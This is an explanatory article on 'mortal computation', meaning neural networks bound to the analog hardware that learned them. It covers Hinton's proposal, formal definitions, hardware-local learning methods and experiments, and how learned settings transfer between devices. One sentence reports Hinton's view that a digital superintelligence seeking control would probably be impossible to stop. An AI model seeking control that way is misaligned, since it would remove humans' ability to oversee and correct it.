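# Mortal computation: AI models bound to the physical hardware that runs them

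## What is mortal computation, and where did the idea come from?

Mortal computation is learned computation that depends on the device that learned it and is lost when that device fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, introduced the name in 2022 while describing a possible future kind of computer made of cheap, imprecise analog parts. A neural network on such a computer would learn to work with the peculiarities of that one machine, and so would be useless on any other. Developers store today's AI models as files, which they can copy and run unchanged on any suitable machine. Hinton calls this immortal computation, and a plainer name for such a model is a portable model.

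Most of what people do with AI models depends on being able to copy them between machines. A company can train a model once and run it on thousands of machines, a thief can steal a model by copying its file, and a government that wants to limit the spread of a dangerous system has to account for copies. A model that existed only in one device would change all of this, if anyone could build a useful one.

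### Weights and the machines that hold them

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the products, and passes on some function of the total. With incoming signals of 3 and 2, and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is −0.5. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples and slightly changing the weights until the outputs are right. No programmer chooses the final weights, which hold everything the network has learned. The networks Hinton had in mind would have around a trillion weights.

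A digital computer stores each weight as a string of binary digits. Its circuits only have to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so two chips can differ slightly in every transistor and still produce identical results. Chips with different designs can too. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, attributes this to the instruction set architecture, which specifies every operation a processor can carry out. Kleiner treats this specification as the boundary between software and hardware. A running program is a list of those operations, with an order to perform them in and rules for how one result feeds into another. The same code therefore runs on any processor that implements the same instruction set, whatever its speed, size or layout.

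Analog hardware represents numbers by continuous physical quantities such as voltage, current or light intensity. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) illustrate how this differs from digital computing with the decay equation dx/dt = −λx, in which a quantity shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. A digital program solves the equation in steps. It starts with x = 1, calculates the rate of change, multiplies that by a short interval such as 0.01, adds the result to x, and repeats the calculation with the new value. The analog program is a wiring diagram. An integrator (a circuit whose output is the running total of its input over time) sends its output through a multiplier set to λ and back into its own input, which makes the output voltage fall along the solution curve. The machine has no stored instructions to fetch, and all its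 parts work at once.

The version most relevant to neural networks is analog in-memory computing, which multiplies inputs by weights inside the memory array that stores the weights. The array is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. This is often a memristor, a resistor that an electrical pulse can set to a new resistance, which it then keeps. Each weight is stored as a resistor's conductance, or how easily current passes through it. When the inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, the current through each crossing equals voltage times conductance, and the currents that reach the same column wire add together. The array therefore multiplies and adds in a single physical step, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation.

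The weight is now a property of a small piece of material, and no two pieces are quite alike. Engineers use the term "device variation" for these differences between devices of the same design. For example, a designer might want a conductance of 0.50 at some crossing, but get 0.53 on one chip and 0.46 on a second. If the network trains on the first chip, the weights around that crossing settle at values that compensate for the extra 0.03. If those settings are then copied to the second chip, they correct for an error that isn't there and leave the chip's real errors uncorrected. The same thing happens at millions of other crossings, and the errors in each layer of the network carry into the next.

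Ulmann and colleagues describe a persistent problem for analog AI. Conductances vary from device to device and respond unevenly to attempts to set them, so the weights a chip holds deviate from the intended ones and the network loses accuracy. An engineer therefore cannot train a network once and copy its weights to other hardware. The network needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will run it, and it may need more later because weights can drift during use. They note that this condition has come to be called mortal computation.

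If "at least fine-tuning" means only a short adjustment, though, the network has brought most of its knowledge to the new chip. And if it was originally trained in ordinary software, somebody still has a digital master copy of its weights, which can be used to set up any number of devices. If one chip fails, little is lost beyond that chip's adjustments. This implies, though the review does not spell it out, that analog hardware alone does not make a computation mortal. The learning also has to happen on the device itself (in-situ training) and leave no record that would work elsewhere. Hinton proposes machines of this stricter kind.

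### Hinton's proposal

Hinton gave a lecture on the idea in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, and its abstract is on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page. According to the abstract, digital computers were designed so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. Making them follow instructions exactly takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets users run the same computation on physically different machines. Hinton had described another drawback in a late 2022 keynote at NeurIPS, the large annual AI research conference. According to ZDNET's report of the talk, *We will see a completely new type of computer*, he said that digital machines leave unused all sorts of "flakey" and unreliable hardware properties that might be useful, because those properties would stop two machines from behaving identically.

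A computer that learns from examples does not need a programmer's exact instructions, so Hinton proposes dropping the requirement, which came with those instructions, that software be separable from hardware. Each device can then run on very low power, with analog parts that nobody has measured carefully, and learn to produce the right outputs using whatever properties those parts have. If one unit responds too strongly, the device learns weights that suit that response. This requires a learning algorithm that can use the hardware's properties without having a good model of them. In Hinton's view, backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, cannot do this because it requires knowing precisely what the network did with each input.

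The drawback is that the weights are useless on any other hardware, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Hinton accepts this, and in an interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake, he compared such machines to brains. He said the connection strengths in one person's brain would be of no use in another's, because their meaning depends on where that person's connections run and how each neuron behaves. He also conceded that computer scientists dislike the idea, because they are used to writing a program once and sending it to a billion computers. He likened a billion mortal computers to "having a billion toddlers", since each would need to be trained separately.

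Hinton hoped this would reduce both energy use and manufacturing costs. According to parts of a ZDNET report copied in a blog post by Benzon (2022), he suggested using memristors for the weights, with a trillion of them working in parallel, in hardware that manufacturers could grow instead of building it in an expensive chip plant. His example was a toaster with something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, inside it for one dollar and a few watts. He did not expect such machines to replace digital computers, which would still do jobs such as keeping track of bank balances.

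Hinton's toaster example is a joke, but it shows where the proposal seems weakest. He told Radical Ventures that a new toaster would be "remarkably stupid" but would improve with time, until its owner could mention that the bread was two-week-old sourdough straight from the fridge and the toaster would adjust. A toaster could plausibly learn about bread in a kitchen, but learning English there would be much harder, since GPT-3 learned it from far more text than any household could speak aloud to an appliance. Someone would have to teach each toaster before it left the factory. In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton proposes doing this by distillation, in which a new analog computer would learn to reproduce an older one's outputs without access to its weights. He calls this process "slow and painful", which is a serious drawback for a product that is supposed to cost a dollar.

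### From toasters to brains, 2022 to 2026

In the 1980s, Carver Mead pursued neuromorphic computing, the design of analog electronic circuits that imitate nervous systems. Osman, in *Death and the computer, or AI's mortal materialism*, connects Hinton's mortal computers with this work. Hinton first described his version near the end of a 2022 paper mainly about the forward-forward algorithm, his proposed replacement for backpropagation. In a passage quoted by Kleiner, he wrote that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". His NeurIPS keynote brought the idea to an audience of thousands.

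Hinton first proposed mortal computation as a way to build cheaper computers, but within about six months he was using it to explain why brains are at a disadvantage. In the abstract of his Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", he described the mortal path but favoured the digital one. Identical digital copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes, and backpropagation scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that big digital systems probably learn far better than brains do and may soon surpass people in intelligence by a wide margin.

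Hinton has kept to that view since. In the abstract for his MIT lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he repeats the Cambridge argument almost word for word and adds that a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control would probably be impossible to stop. He used the same title for the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* on 19 February 2024 and the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* on 2 June 2025. In the Bristol abstract, he states the condition for immortality more exactly than he had before: a digital system can survive the destruction of all its hardware as long as its connection strengths are stored somewhere. This immortality belongs to the stored weights, and it lasts only while a copy survives and somebody can build a machine to run it.

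Hinton made the comparison twice more in January 2026. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unofficial summary of a public lecture in Hobart, reports him saying that one could destroy every computer, keep the weights on tape, and bring the system back on new machines. Brains can't be restored this way, he said, but in exchange they use little energy and are easy to make. A second Stellar Moments summary, also headed *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), reports the same trade-off in his *Living with Alien Beings* lecture at Queen's University on 29 January. In both summaries, the mortal computer is the human brain. Hinton doesn't withdraw his 2022 engineering idea in either one, but he now cites mortal computation mainly to explain that digital systems, unlike brains, can survive the destruction of their hardware.

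### What counts as mortal

Hinton described mortal computation without defining it formally. Kleiner, who works on the mathematics of consciousness, defined a computation as mortal if and only if it is not immortal. A computation is immortal if and only if there is a class of reference computations from which it can be put together, by performing them in some order and using the results of some as inputs to others. Kleiner modeled the reference class on the instruction set. Under this definition, any system that can perform an immortal computation must also be able to perform the reference computations that make it up.

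A spreadsheet is immortal on this definition because it comes down to additions, comparisons and movements of data, which every processor with the right instruction set provides. A network that learned on one memristor array relies instead on how the particular piece of material at each crossing behaves at a given voltage, and no other chip has that operation in its instruction set.

Read literally, the definition makes no computation mortal, because one can always choose *c* itself as the only reference computation, and *c* is then trivially built from the reference class. Kleiner's surrounding text avoids this by tying the reference class to operations shared by a whole class of hardware. But the definition doesn't specify how closely two devices must match to share an operation. Two arrays whose conductances agree to within one percent might count as sharing their operations for a network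 that recognises handwritten digits, but not for one that writes software. Kleiner draws a sharp line between mortal and immortal computation, whereas the loss of accuracy that Ulmann and colleagues describe comes in degrees.

In a footnote, Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton, which differ over whether mortal computation is new in principle. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of step-by-step calculation, can carry out anything that an ordinary computer program can. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is a Turing computation that an outside programmer does not fully know. On the ontic reading, it goes beyond the Turing model because it uses physical properties that no Turing machine has. Hinton's 2022 wording gives some support to each reading. He wrote of unknown variations in how a system is connected, which suggests the epistemic reading, and of nonlinearities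 that differ between pieces of hardware, which Kleiner takes to suggest the ontic one.

Kleiner, and separately Ororbia and Friston, have extended the term well beyond chips. Kleiner uses it in an argument about computational functionalism, the view that to be conscious is to carry out a certain computation. If that view is right, every conscious system can perform that computation. If some conscious animal cannot be programmed, because it cannot perform the basic operations of any instruction set, then the computation cannot be a program. Since programming languages can express every Turing computation, it must be a mortal one. Kleiner takes this as an initial reason to doubt that present AI can be conscious, but allows that an immortal computation might somehow realise a mortal one. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) presents a theory of intelligence as the activity of a body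 that has to keep itself in existence. In this theory, a mortal computer has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and internal states, such as temperature or fatigue, that it must keep within limits. It does so by acting, learning and altering its own structure, and its hardware and software are designed together. The paper's existing examples include xenobots (small self-healing machines made of frog cells), cultures of human brain tissue, and the homeostat, an electromechanical device that searched through its own switch settings until it was stable again. A toaster chip that had learned its own quirks but did nothing to preserve itself would be mortal in Hinton's sense but would not meet Ororbia and Friston's definition.

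The argument about consciousness works only on the ontic reading. It assumes that every Turing computation can be written as a program. Programs are immortal by definition, so a mortal computation could not then be a Turing computation, even an unrecognized one. Kleiner does not conclude that the argument requires the ontic reading, and presents both readings as open. The epistemic reading is enough for the practical claims about mortal computers, such as that one chip's settings will fail on another, or that a thief would gain little by reading them out. These claims require only that nobody knows the device well enough to reproduce what it does.

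It is also much more likely than the other for electronic hardware. In the theory section of the review by Ulmann and colleagues, Olivier Bournez explains that an idealised analog computer made of adders, multipliers and integrators can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine over a closed and bounded range of inputs. Some theoretical analog machines can compute more, but only because they use real numbers with unlimited precision, each of which can hold an unlimited amount of information. They lose this advantage if the computation has to withstand even arbitrarily small disturbances, and every real chip has noise. The machines made of adders, multipliers and integrators also match Turing machines in efficiency. Whatever a Turing machine can compute in a reasonable (polynomial) time, they can compute along a solution curve of polynomial length, and vice versa.

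A digital computer could therefore, in principle, imitate a mortal one if somebody had the numbers that describe it. On the epistemic reading, a device is mortal only as long as those numbers are unknown. Anyone who measured every part of it closely enough could write out its behaviour in shared operations, which would make its knowledge portable. This is an inference from the footnote, and Kleiner does not state it, but it makes a device's mortality depend on how hard the device is to measure. Hinton told Radical Ventures that uploading a person would require knowing every connection in the brain, every delay in transmission, how each neuron's behaviour changes with its recent activity, and the chemicals in its local blood supply. An array of memristors has fewer properties to measure, though their values drift.

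## How can a device learn when nobody knows exactly how its parts behave?

When a network gives a wrong answer during training, the training method has to decide whether to raise or lower each weight, and by how much. Developers of ordinary AI models calculate these changes from a complete description of the network. A mortal computer has no such description because nobody has measured its parts. Researchers have found several ways for a device to learn without one. Some work well on small problems, but nobody has yet used any of them to train hardware anywhere near as large as a language model.

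### What backpropagation needs to know

Backpropagation is easiest to follow in a network with two weights in a row. An input x passes through the first weight, w₁, to a unit that applies some function f, so the unit's output is h = f(w₁x). The second weight, w₂, turns this into the network's output, y = w₂h. If the right answer is t, a common measure of the error, called the loss, is L = ½(y − t)². The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes:

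∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × f′(w₁x) × x

Each weight then moves a small step against its gradient, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

The gradient for w₂ uses only the error at the output and the signal that reached w₂. The gradient for w₁ also uses the value of w₂ and the slope of the unit's response, f′. In a deeper network, the gradient for an early weight includes a weight and a slope from every later layer. A digital computer has exact values for all of these because it has just used them to calculate the output.

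On an analog chip, w₂ might be 0.46 where the design specifies 0.50, and each unit might have a slightly different slope. These errors multiply from layer to layer. If each layer's factor were 10% too large, the gradient after ten layers would be about 2.6 times its correct size. Real errors also differ from unit to unit, so the overall correction points in the wrong direction. Scellier (2020) explains in *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* that small mismatches between parts accumulate until it is very difficult to predict what a large analog circuit will do.

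Even with a good model, the chip would need to send the error backwards through the same weights. A grid of memristors can do this in principle, since resistors conduct in both directions. But Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, point out that the chip would need extra circuits to reverse the signals, and memory to hold every layer's outputs until the error came back. Of the earlier experiments they list on memristive hardware, one ran the backward pass in the hardware itself. It used six devices and learned XOR, the rule that an output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

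A method called feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights, so nobody has to know w₂. However, *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard version still uses the slopes and usually loses some accuracy.

### Changing the weights and measuring the error

The most direct alternative is to change a weight slightly and see whether the loss goes up or down. If adding a small amount ε to one weight changes the loss from L to L′, the update is:

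w ← w − η (L′ − L)/ε

The method uses only the device's final error, so nobody needs to know how the parts inside behave. The measured error already includes the effects of any oddities in the hardware.

The trouble is that a network with N weights needs N trials to estimate one full gradient, whereas backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. Even at a billion trials a second, the trillion-weight device Hinton imagined would need about 17 minutes for a single update, and training a large network takes a great many updates.

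It is possible to change all the weights at once. Each weight i gets its own random change δᵢ, equal to either +ε or −ε, and the device measures the total change in the loss, ΔL. The update is then:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η ΔL δᵢ/ε²

When every weight is changed at once by a small random amount δ of size ε, the change in loss, ΔL, is roughly the sum of each weight's gradient times its own δ. Multiplying ΔL by δᵢ and dividing by ε² gives the gradient for weight i plus a term with a random sign from each of the other weights. These extra terms average out to zero over many trials. But larger networks have more of them, which makes the estimate noisier, so the device has to take more measurements or smaller steps. Compared with changing one weight at a time, this method needs fewer trials per update but more updates.

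In *Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform*, Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025) used this method on a chip that computes with light. The chip learned to separate two groups of points with over 90% accuracy when the boundary was a straight line, and over 80% when the task required a curved function, which the researchers programmed into digital electronics beside the chip. They also rotated the straight boundary every 800 seconds without signaling the change to the system, and for most angles accuracy recovered to about 85% within ten passes through the data. A drifting analog device would need this kind of continuous adjustment. But the experiment had only two weights, and the largest network the researchers tried, with 210 weights, was simulated.

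A cruder version keeps a random change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind in which a network of magnetic devices distinguished two drone models with 100% test accuracy. The hardware ran the forward pass, and an ordinary computer calculated and compared the losses.

### Combining a real device with a rough model

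Physics-aware training makes backpropagation usable again by relaxing the demand for an exact model. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, introduced it as a loop with five steps:

1. Feed an input and the current settings into the physical device.
2. Let the device produce its output.
3. Compare that output with the right answer.
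4. Use a digital model of the device to estimate the gradient.
5. Change the settings and repeat.

If y is the output measured on the device and f_model is the digital model, the update is:

θ ← θ − η (∂L/∂y) × (∂f_model/∂θ)

θ stands for the device's adjustable settings. The error, ∂L/∂y, comes from the real device, and only the second factor comes from the model. That factor can be somewhat wrong as long as the resulting step moves θ roughly in a direction that lowers L.

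Wright and colleagues tested physics-aware training on laser pulses passing through a crystal, which they used as a five-layer network with about 250 physical settings to identify spoken vowels. When they trained entirely in a very accurate digital model of the crystal and transferred the settings, the device reached at most about 40% accuracy. Physics-aware training reached 93%. Small modelling errors had built up through the five simulated layers, whereas in physics-aware training each layer started from the signal that actually reached it. The same method trained a vibrating metal plate to recognise handwritten digits with 87% accuracy, and a simple transistor circuit with 93%.

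This is strong evidence that a device can learn despite its own quirks, but a digital computer still has to run a model of the device for every update, and someone has to build that model first. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) objects that errors in the model's gradients can still compound in deep networks, and that the physical system can only grow as large as the computer can simulate. Momeni and colleagues' review cites a later optical network with 10,000 parameters, which is still tiny but shows that the method works beyond a few hundred settings.

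Wright and colleagues' method also makes a device less mortal, though they do not discuss mortal computation. A model good enough to train the device partly describes it, so the model might help somebody reproduce what the device does.

### Training each layer separately

The forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed together with mortal computation, has no backward pass. Each layer has its own objective, which is to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. For a photograph of a polar bear, real data might be the image with the label "polar bear", and false data the same image with the label "panda".

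The strength of a layer's response is called its goodness, G, and is the sum of the squares of its units' outputs. The layer should bring G above a threshold θ for real data and below it for false data. In the version that Renaudineau and colleagues used, the weight from input j to unit i changes by:

Δwᵢⱼ = η [hᵢ⁺xⱼ⁺/(1 + exp(G⁺ − θ)) − hᵢ⁻xⱼ⁻/(1 + exp(θ − G⁻))]

This formula leaves out some constants and uses one threshold where the experiment had two. The x's are signals entering the layer and the h's are signals leaving it, marked with a plus for real data and a minus for false data. The first term strengthens connections that were active on real data, and the second weakens those that were active on false data. When the layer gives the right response, the exponential becomes large and the change shrinks towards zero. Everything in the formula is available at the layer itself, so no error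 has to come back from the output.

The rule still assumes that each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and blocks negative totals. If a physical layer behaves differently, the rule no longer gives the exact gradient of that layer's goal. *PhyFF* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) adapted the algorithm to physical layers without complete knowledge of their physics, and a related method has trained acoustic, microwave and optical networks. According to the 2024 review, even this related method uses some knowledge of how each layer behaves. Forward-forward training removes the need to know how errors pass between layers, but it leaves some uncertainty about what happens inside each one.

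### The 2026 memristor experiment

Renaudineau and colleagues ran the largest test so far of forward-only learning on memristors, using arrays of up to 8,064 devices. The networks had to sort photographs of bears into four species: brown bear, sloth bear, polar bear and giant panda. Each weight was the difference between the conductances of two memristors, so it could be positive or negative.

Setting a memristor to an exact conductance normally takes repeated pulses and checks. The researchers instead applied a single pulse of less than one volt, which lowered the conductance by a small and unpredictable amount. They pulsed one memristor in each weight's pair to lower the weight and the other to raise it. They ignored small gradients and used only the sign of large ones, so the direction of each change was important but its size mattered little. They used the memristors without screening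 them, although a noticeable minority responded irregularly.

Researchers compared two forward-only rules with backpropagation, training two-layer networks five times with each. Forward-forward reached an average test accuracy of 89.5%, and backpropagation reached 90.0%. Competitive forward, a variant of forward-forward that gives each class its own cluster of units and needs no false data, reached 89.6%. Software networks reached about 93.8%, so the unpredictable hardware lowered accuracy by roughly four percentage points with all three rules.

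The differences between the three rules were not statistically significant, though with only five runs each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two. The forward-only networks were also larger, with 4,032 weights provided by 8,064 devices. The backpropagation network had 1,728 weights, connecting 32 inputs, 48 hidden units and 4 outputs. The forward-only rules may have needed the extra weights to match backpropagation.

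The trained networks kept most of their accuracy for at least a month. One trained with competitive forward showed no drop over two months, although its starting accuracy of 88% was slightly below average. One trained with backpropagation was stable for a week but had lost about three points after a month. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater redundancy of the forward-only network, which was larger, so the result is not clear evidence that the learning rule made it more stable.

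Much of the system was software. An existing image-recognition network on an ordinary computer first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristor network learned only to classify those. The array that held the two-layer networks could not multiply signals by its weights, so the computer read every conductance from the physical memristors and did the multiplications. It also calculated the updates, which were then applied to the memristors. In a separate test with a single layer, the chip performed the multiplications, though the computer still calculated the gradients. That network averaged 69.5% accuracy.

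The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can learn when its weights respond unpredictably to each update. It is much weaker evidence that learning works on hardware whose forward computation nobody knows, because the computer had measured every weight before using it. Those measurements are also why backpropagation worked so well as a comparison. Because the computer read out the whole network at every step, it always had a digital record of what the device had learned. A truly mortal computer would not leave such a record.

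### Why forward-forward falls behind

A four-way choice between bears is a weak test of a method meant to train large networks. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) compared forward-forward with backpropagation on ordinary digital hardware, where device variation plays no part. They trained language models of five sizes and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

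With 7 million parameters, backpropagation reached a perplexity of 138 and forward-forward reached 516. With 124 million, backpropagation reached 28 and forward-forward reached 258, so forward-forward's perplexity grew from 3.7 to 9.2 times that of backpropagation. Forward-forward also stopped improving as models grew, and its result for the largest model was slightly worse than for one less than half the size.

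Wu and colleagues give two reasons. All the layers change at once, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. In deep networks, the later layers also tend to respond to different inputs in increasingly similar ways, so they add little that is new. Backpropagation counters this by sending different errors back to every layer when two inputs need different answers.

They also directly measured how much accuracy is lost by separating the layers. They divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let error signals travel within each block but not between blocks. Accuracy was 53% when each layer was its own block and 79% when all 12 layers formed a single block, still trained with the forward-forward goal. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%. In this network, most of the gap between 53% and 86% therefore came from cutting off communication between layers, which is also what makes the method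 attractive for analog hardware.

Other kinds of layer-by-layer training do better. When each layer learned to predict the next word itself, the largest language model reached a perplexity of 42, much closer to backpropagation's 28, though that gap also widened as the models grew. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) reports the first successful use of a forward-forward method on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These methods can therefore work beyond toy problems, but the language results suggest the original algorithm is a poor candidate for Hinton's talking toaster.

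### Letting the circuit find the gradient

Equilibrium propagation can train networks in which every part influences every other part, and it uses the device's physics to carry the error signal through the network. It applies to systems that settle into a state that minimizes energy or a similar quantity. In a simple network of resistors, for example, the voltages settle into the pattern that loses the least power as heat.

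Training compares two such states. First the circuit receives an input and settles freely. Then something pushes its outputs slightly towards the right answer, and the whole circuit settles again. If E is the energy and β is the strength of the push, each adjustable setting θ changes by:

Δθ = −(η/β) [∂E/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂E/∂θ in the free state]

As β gets smaller, this update approaches the step that backpropagation would take. Nobody has to calculate how the error travels through the network, because the circuit's response to the push contains that information.

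Contrastive local learning is a closely related method for electrical circuits. In the version that Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, studied, every connection is a transistor, and the voltage on its gate, which controls how easily it conducts, serves as the weight. The update is:

ΔV_gate = −γ [(v_nudged)² − (v_free)²]

Here v is the voltage across that transistor and γ sets the size of the step. Suppose v is 0.30 volts in the free state and 0.32 volts in the nudged state. The difference between the squares is 0.0124, so with γ = 1 the gate voltage falls by about 12 millivolts. The transistor then conducts a little less easily, which tends to increase the voltage across it, as the nudge did. This adjustment requires no information about any other transistor.

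The hard part is comparing the free and nudged states, which do not exist at the same time. A device can store the voltages from the first state in memory, which adds hardware, or it can use two copies of the circuit, one for each state. These transistor circuits have used two copies. But no two analog circuits are identical, so differences between the copies affect the comparison, which was meant to let the device learn despite such differences.

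Pandey and colleagues included this problem in their simulations. The largest physical circuit of this kind had 32 transistors, and their smallest new simulated circuit had 147. It learned to classify radar returns from the upper atmosphere, getting 69 of 71 test cases right (97.2%). A simulated circuit with 1,247 transistors recognised handwritten digits with 98.06% accuracy, compared with about 96% for standard linear methods. When they added measurement noise and differences between transistors, including between the two copies, average accuracy was 95.3% on the radar task and 96.9% on the digits.

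The largest circuit had 13,664 transistors and generated text. It was trained on 5,762 sentences about quantum mechanics, with a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols, and predicted the next word or symbol from up to seven previous ones. At one setting, 94.8% of its sentences followed the grammar of the training material, and 72.7% did not appear in that material. At a more conservative setting, every sentence was grammatical and 57.2% were new.

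This circuit has 112 inputs and 122 outputs, and each transistor connects an input directly to an output. It has no hidden layers, so training it doesn't require finding which distant weight caused a mistake, the problem backpropagation was invented to solve. The digit circuit has no hidden layers either. The radar circuit has five hidden nodes, but training changed the gate voltages leading into them by an average of only 4.7 millivolts, compared with 546 for the direct connections from inputs to outputs. The simulations suggest that these circuits can learn despite noise and mismatched parts, but they don't show whether a deep circuit would learn this way.

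A different kind of simulation gives better evidence about depth. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer image network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. They used graphics processors throughout, and say it is unclear whether hardware could run this type of network efficiently. Still, the small gap suggests that the learning rule itself can train a fairly deep network, which nobody has shown for the original forward-forward algorithm.

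### How far this is from a language model

The methods differ in how much people must know about the device and how much of the work a digital computer does.

| Method | What someone must know about the device | Role of a digital computer | Size of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing weights | Only how to measure its error | No model needed, but experiments used digital equipment to measure or compare errors | 2 weights on the photonic chip of Guo and colleagues; 210 simulated |
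| Physics-aware training | A roughly correct model of the whole device | Essential for every update | About 250 physical settings for Wright and colleagues; 10,000 parameters in later optical work |
| Forward-forward | Roughly how each layer responds to its own weights | Not essential in principle, but it did the multiplications and updates for the two-layer memristor networks | Up to 8,064 memristors for Renaudineau and colleagues |
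| Equilibrium propagation and contrastive learning | That the circuit settles to a minimum, and how each part contributes | Not needed for updates if the circuit can compare both states itself | 32 transistors built; 13,664 simulated by Pandey and colleagues |

All of these systems are tiny compared with a language model. GPT-3, the 2020 model in Hinton's toaster example, has 175 billion parameters, about 43 million times as many as the largest memristor network in the bear experiment and 13 million times as many as the simulated text circuit. Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion. Leading developers now rarely publish the size of their models, so these comparisons use older ones and probably understate the gap. Large language models also learn from trillions of words and word fragments, while the text circuit had fewer than six thousand sentences.

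Building bigger chips would close only part of this gap. Forward-forward falls further behind backpropagation as networks grow, even on perfect digital hardware, so a larger memristor array alone would not make it competitive. Equilibrium propagation looks more promising because it stays close to backpropagation in a deep simulated network, but it needs a circuit that settles reliably, carries signals in both directions and compares two states accurately. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is now the physical systems more than the learning rule. *Beyond Silicon*, a 2026 review, also describes training in physical networks as less mature than large-scale digital backpropagation.

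These methods may be useful for repairing networks sooner than for training them from scratch, because repair is easier. In *Lock-in EP*, Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp (2026) adapted equilibrium propagation to networks of oscillators by making the nudge rise and fall at a steady frequency and measuring each oscillator's response at that frequency. They started with digitally trained weights, altered them to imitate drift and faulty parts, and recovered much of the lost performance when the damage was moderate. They have tested the method only on shallow networks. A device maintained this way would adapt to its own hardware, but it would not be mortal in Hinton's strict sense, because it would have started from a digital master copy.

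## Can what one analog device has learned be copied to another?

Suppose a device has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each passes through a part with an adjustable setting, w, and a fixed gain, g, which depends on how that part came out of the factory. The device adds the results:

y = g₁w₁x₁ + g₂w₂x₂

The designers wanted both gains to be 1, but on device A they are 1.2 and 0.8. Training gives A settings of 0.833 and 1.25. Its effective weights are 1.2 × 0.833 and 0.8 × 1.25, which both come to 1, so A adds its two inputs. The settings differ only because they correct for A's faults.

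Device B has gains of 0.9 and 1.1. With A's settings, its effective weights are 0.75 and 1.375. For inputs of 1 and 1, B outputs 2.125 and A outputs 2, a difference a user might not notice. For inputs of 1 and −1, B outputs −0.625 when the answer should be 0.

The repair is easy. An engineer sets both of B's weights to 1, sends a signal of 1 into one input and 0 into the other, and reads the first input's gain off the output. Doing this for each input gives gains of 0.9 and 1.1. The right settings for B are A's effective weights divided by B's gains, or 1.111 and 0.909. The same two test signals make device A output its effective weights, so nobody has to open it up. Copying what A learned to B therefore takes four measurements, two on each device.

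Scellier writes that nobody can make a perfect clone of an analog device. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes each network that learns on such hardware as intrinsically tied to it. The example is consistent with Scellier's point, since B's gains don't change and it never becomes a clone of A, but B only has to do the same job as A, which is inconsistent with the review's claim.

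Binas, Neil and colleagues (2016), in *Precise deep neural network computation on imprecise low-power analog hardware*, took this kind of measurement on a real chip with three layers of seven artificial neurons. Each neuron output zero for negative totals and multiplied positive ones by a slope that varied from neuron to neuron. They measured all 21 slopes by routing signals through one neuron at a time, put the slopes into a software model of the chip, trained the model, and loaded the resulting weights onto the chip. The chip then classified every iris flower in the test set correctly. A simulated circuit with more than 25,000 weights reached 98.0% on handwritten digits, matching the best network without device variation.

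Binas and colleagues needed one measurement per neuron because most of the variation in their design came from the neuron circuits, and much less from the weights. Their network has only a few hundred neurons, so measuring it takes little work. Training takes more, since every chip needs its own run. They suggest starting each run from an ideal pretrained network and fine-tuning it.

### What can defeat the repair

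Device A was easy to measure because each input reached the output through a single setting. In a network with several layers, the output depends on products of many settings. If one chip has twice the weight in one layer and half the weight in the next, the two changes can cancel, and measurements at the output will not reveal either. Engineers can avoid this by adding circuits that read each setting directly, as Renaudineau and colleagues did with their memristors. Without such circuits, they have to work out many unknowns at once.

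Even a readable part may not have a single gain. Suppose B's first part responds to a signal u = w₁x₁ with 0.9u − 0.1u³, so its gain falls as the signal grows. The repaired setting of 1.111 still works for very small inputs, but for an input of 1 the part's output is 0.86, 14% too low. Raising the setting to 1.45 fixes that input but makes the response to small ones 30% too strong. No setting is right for both, so the engineer has to accept some error or retrain the network to account for the curve.

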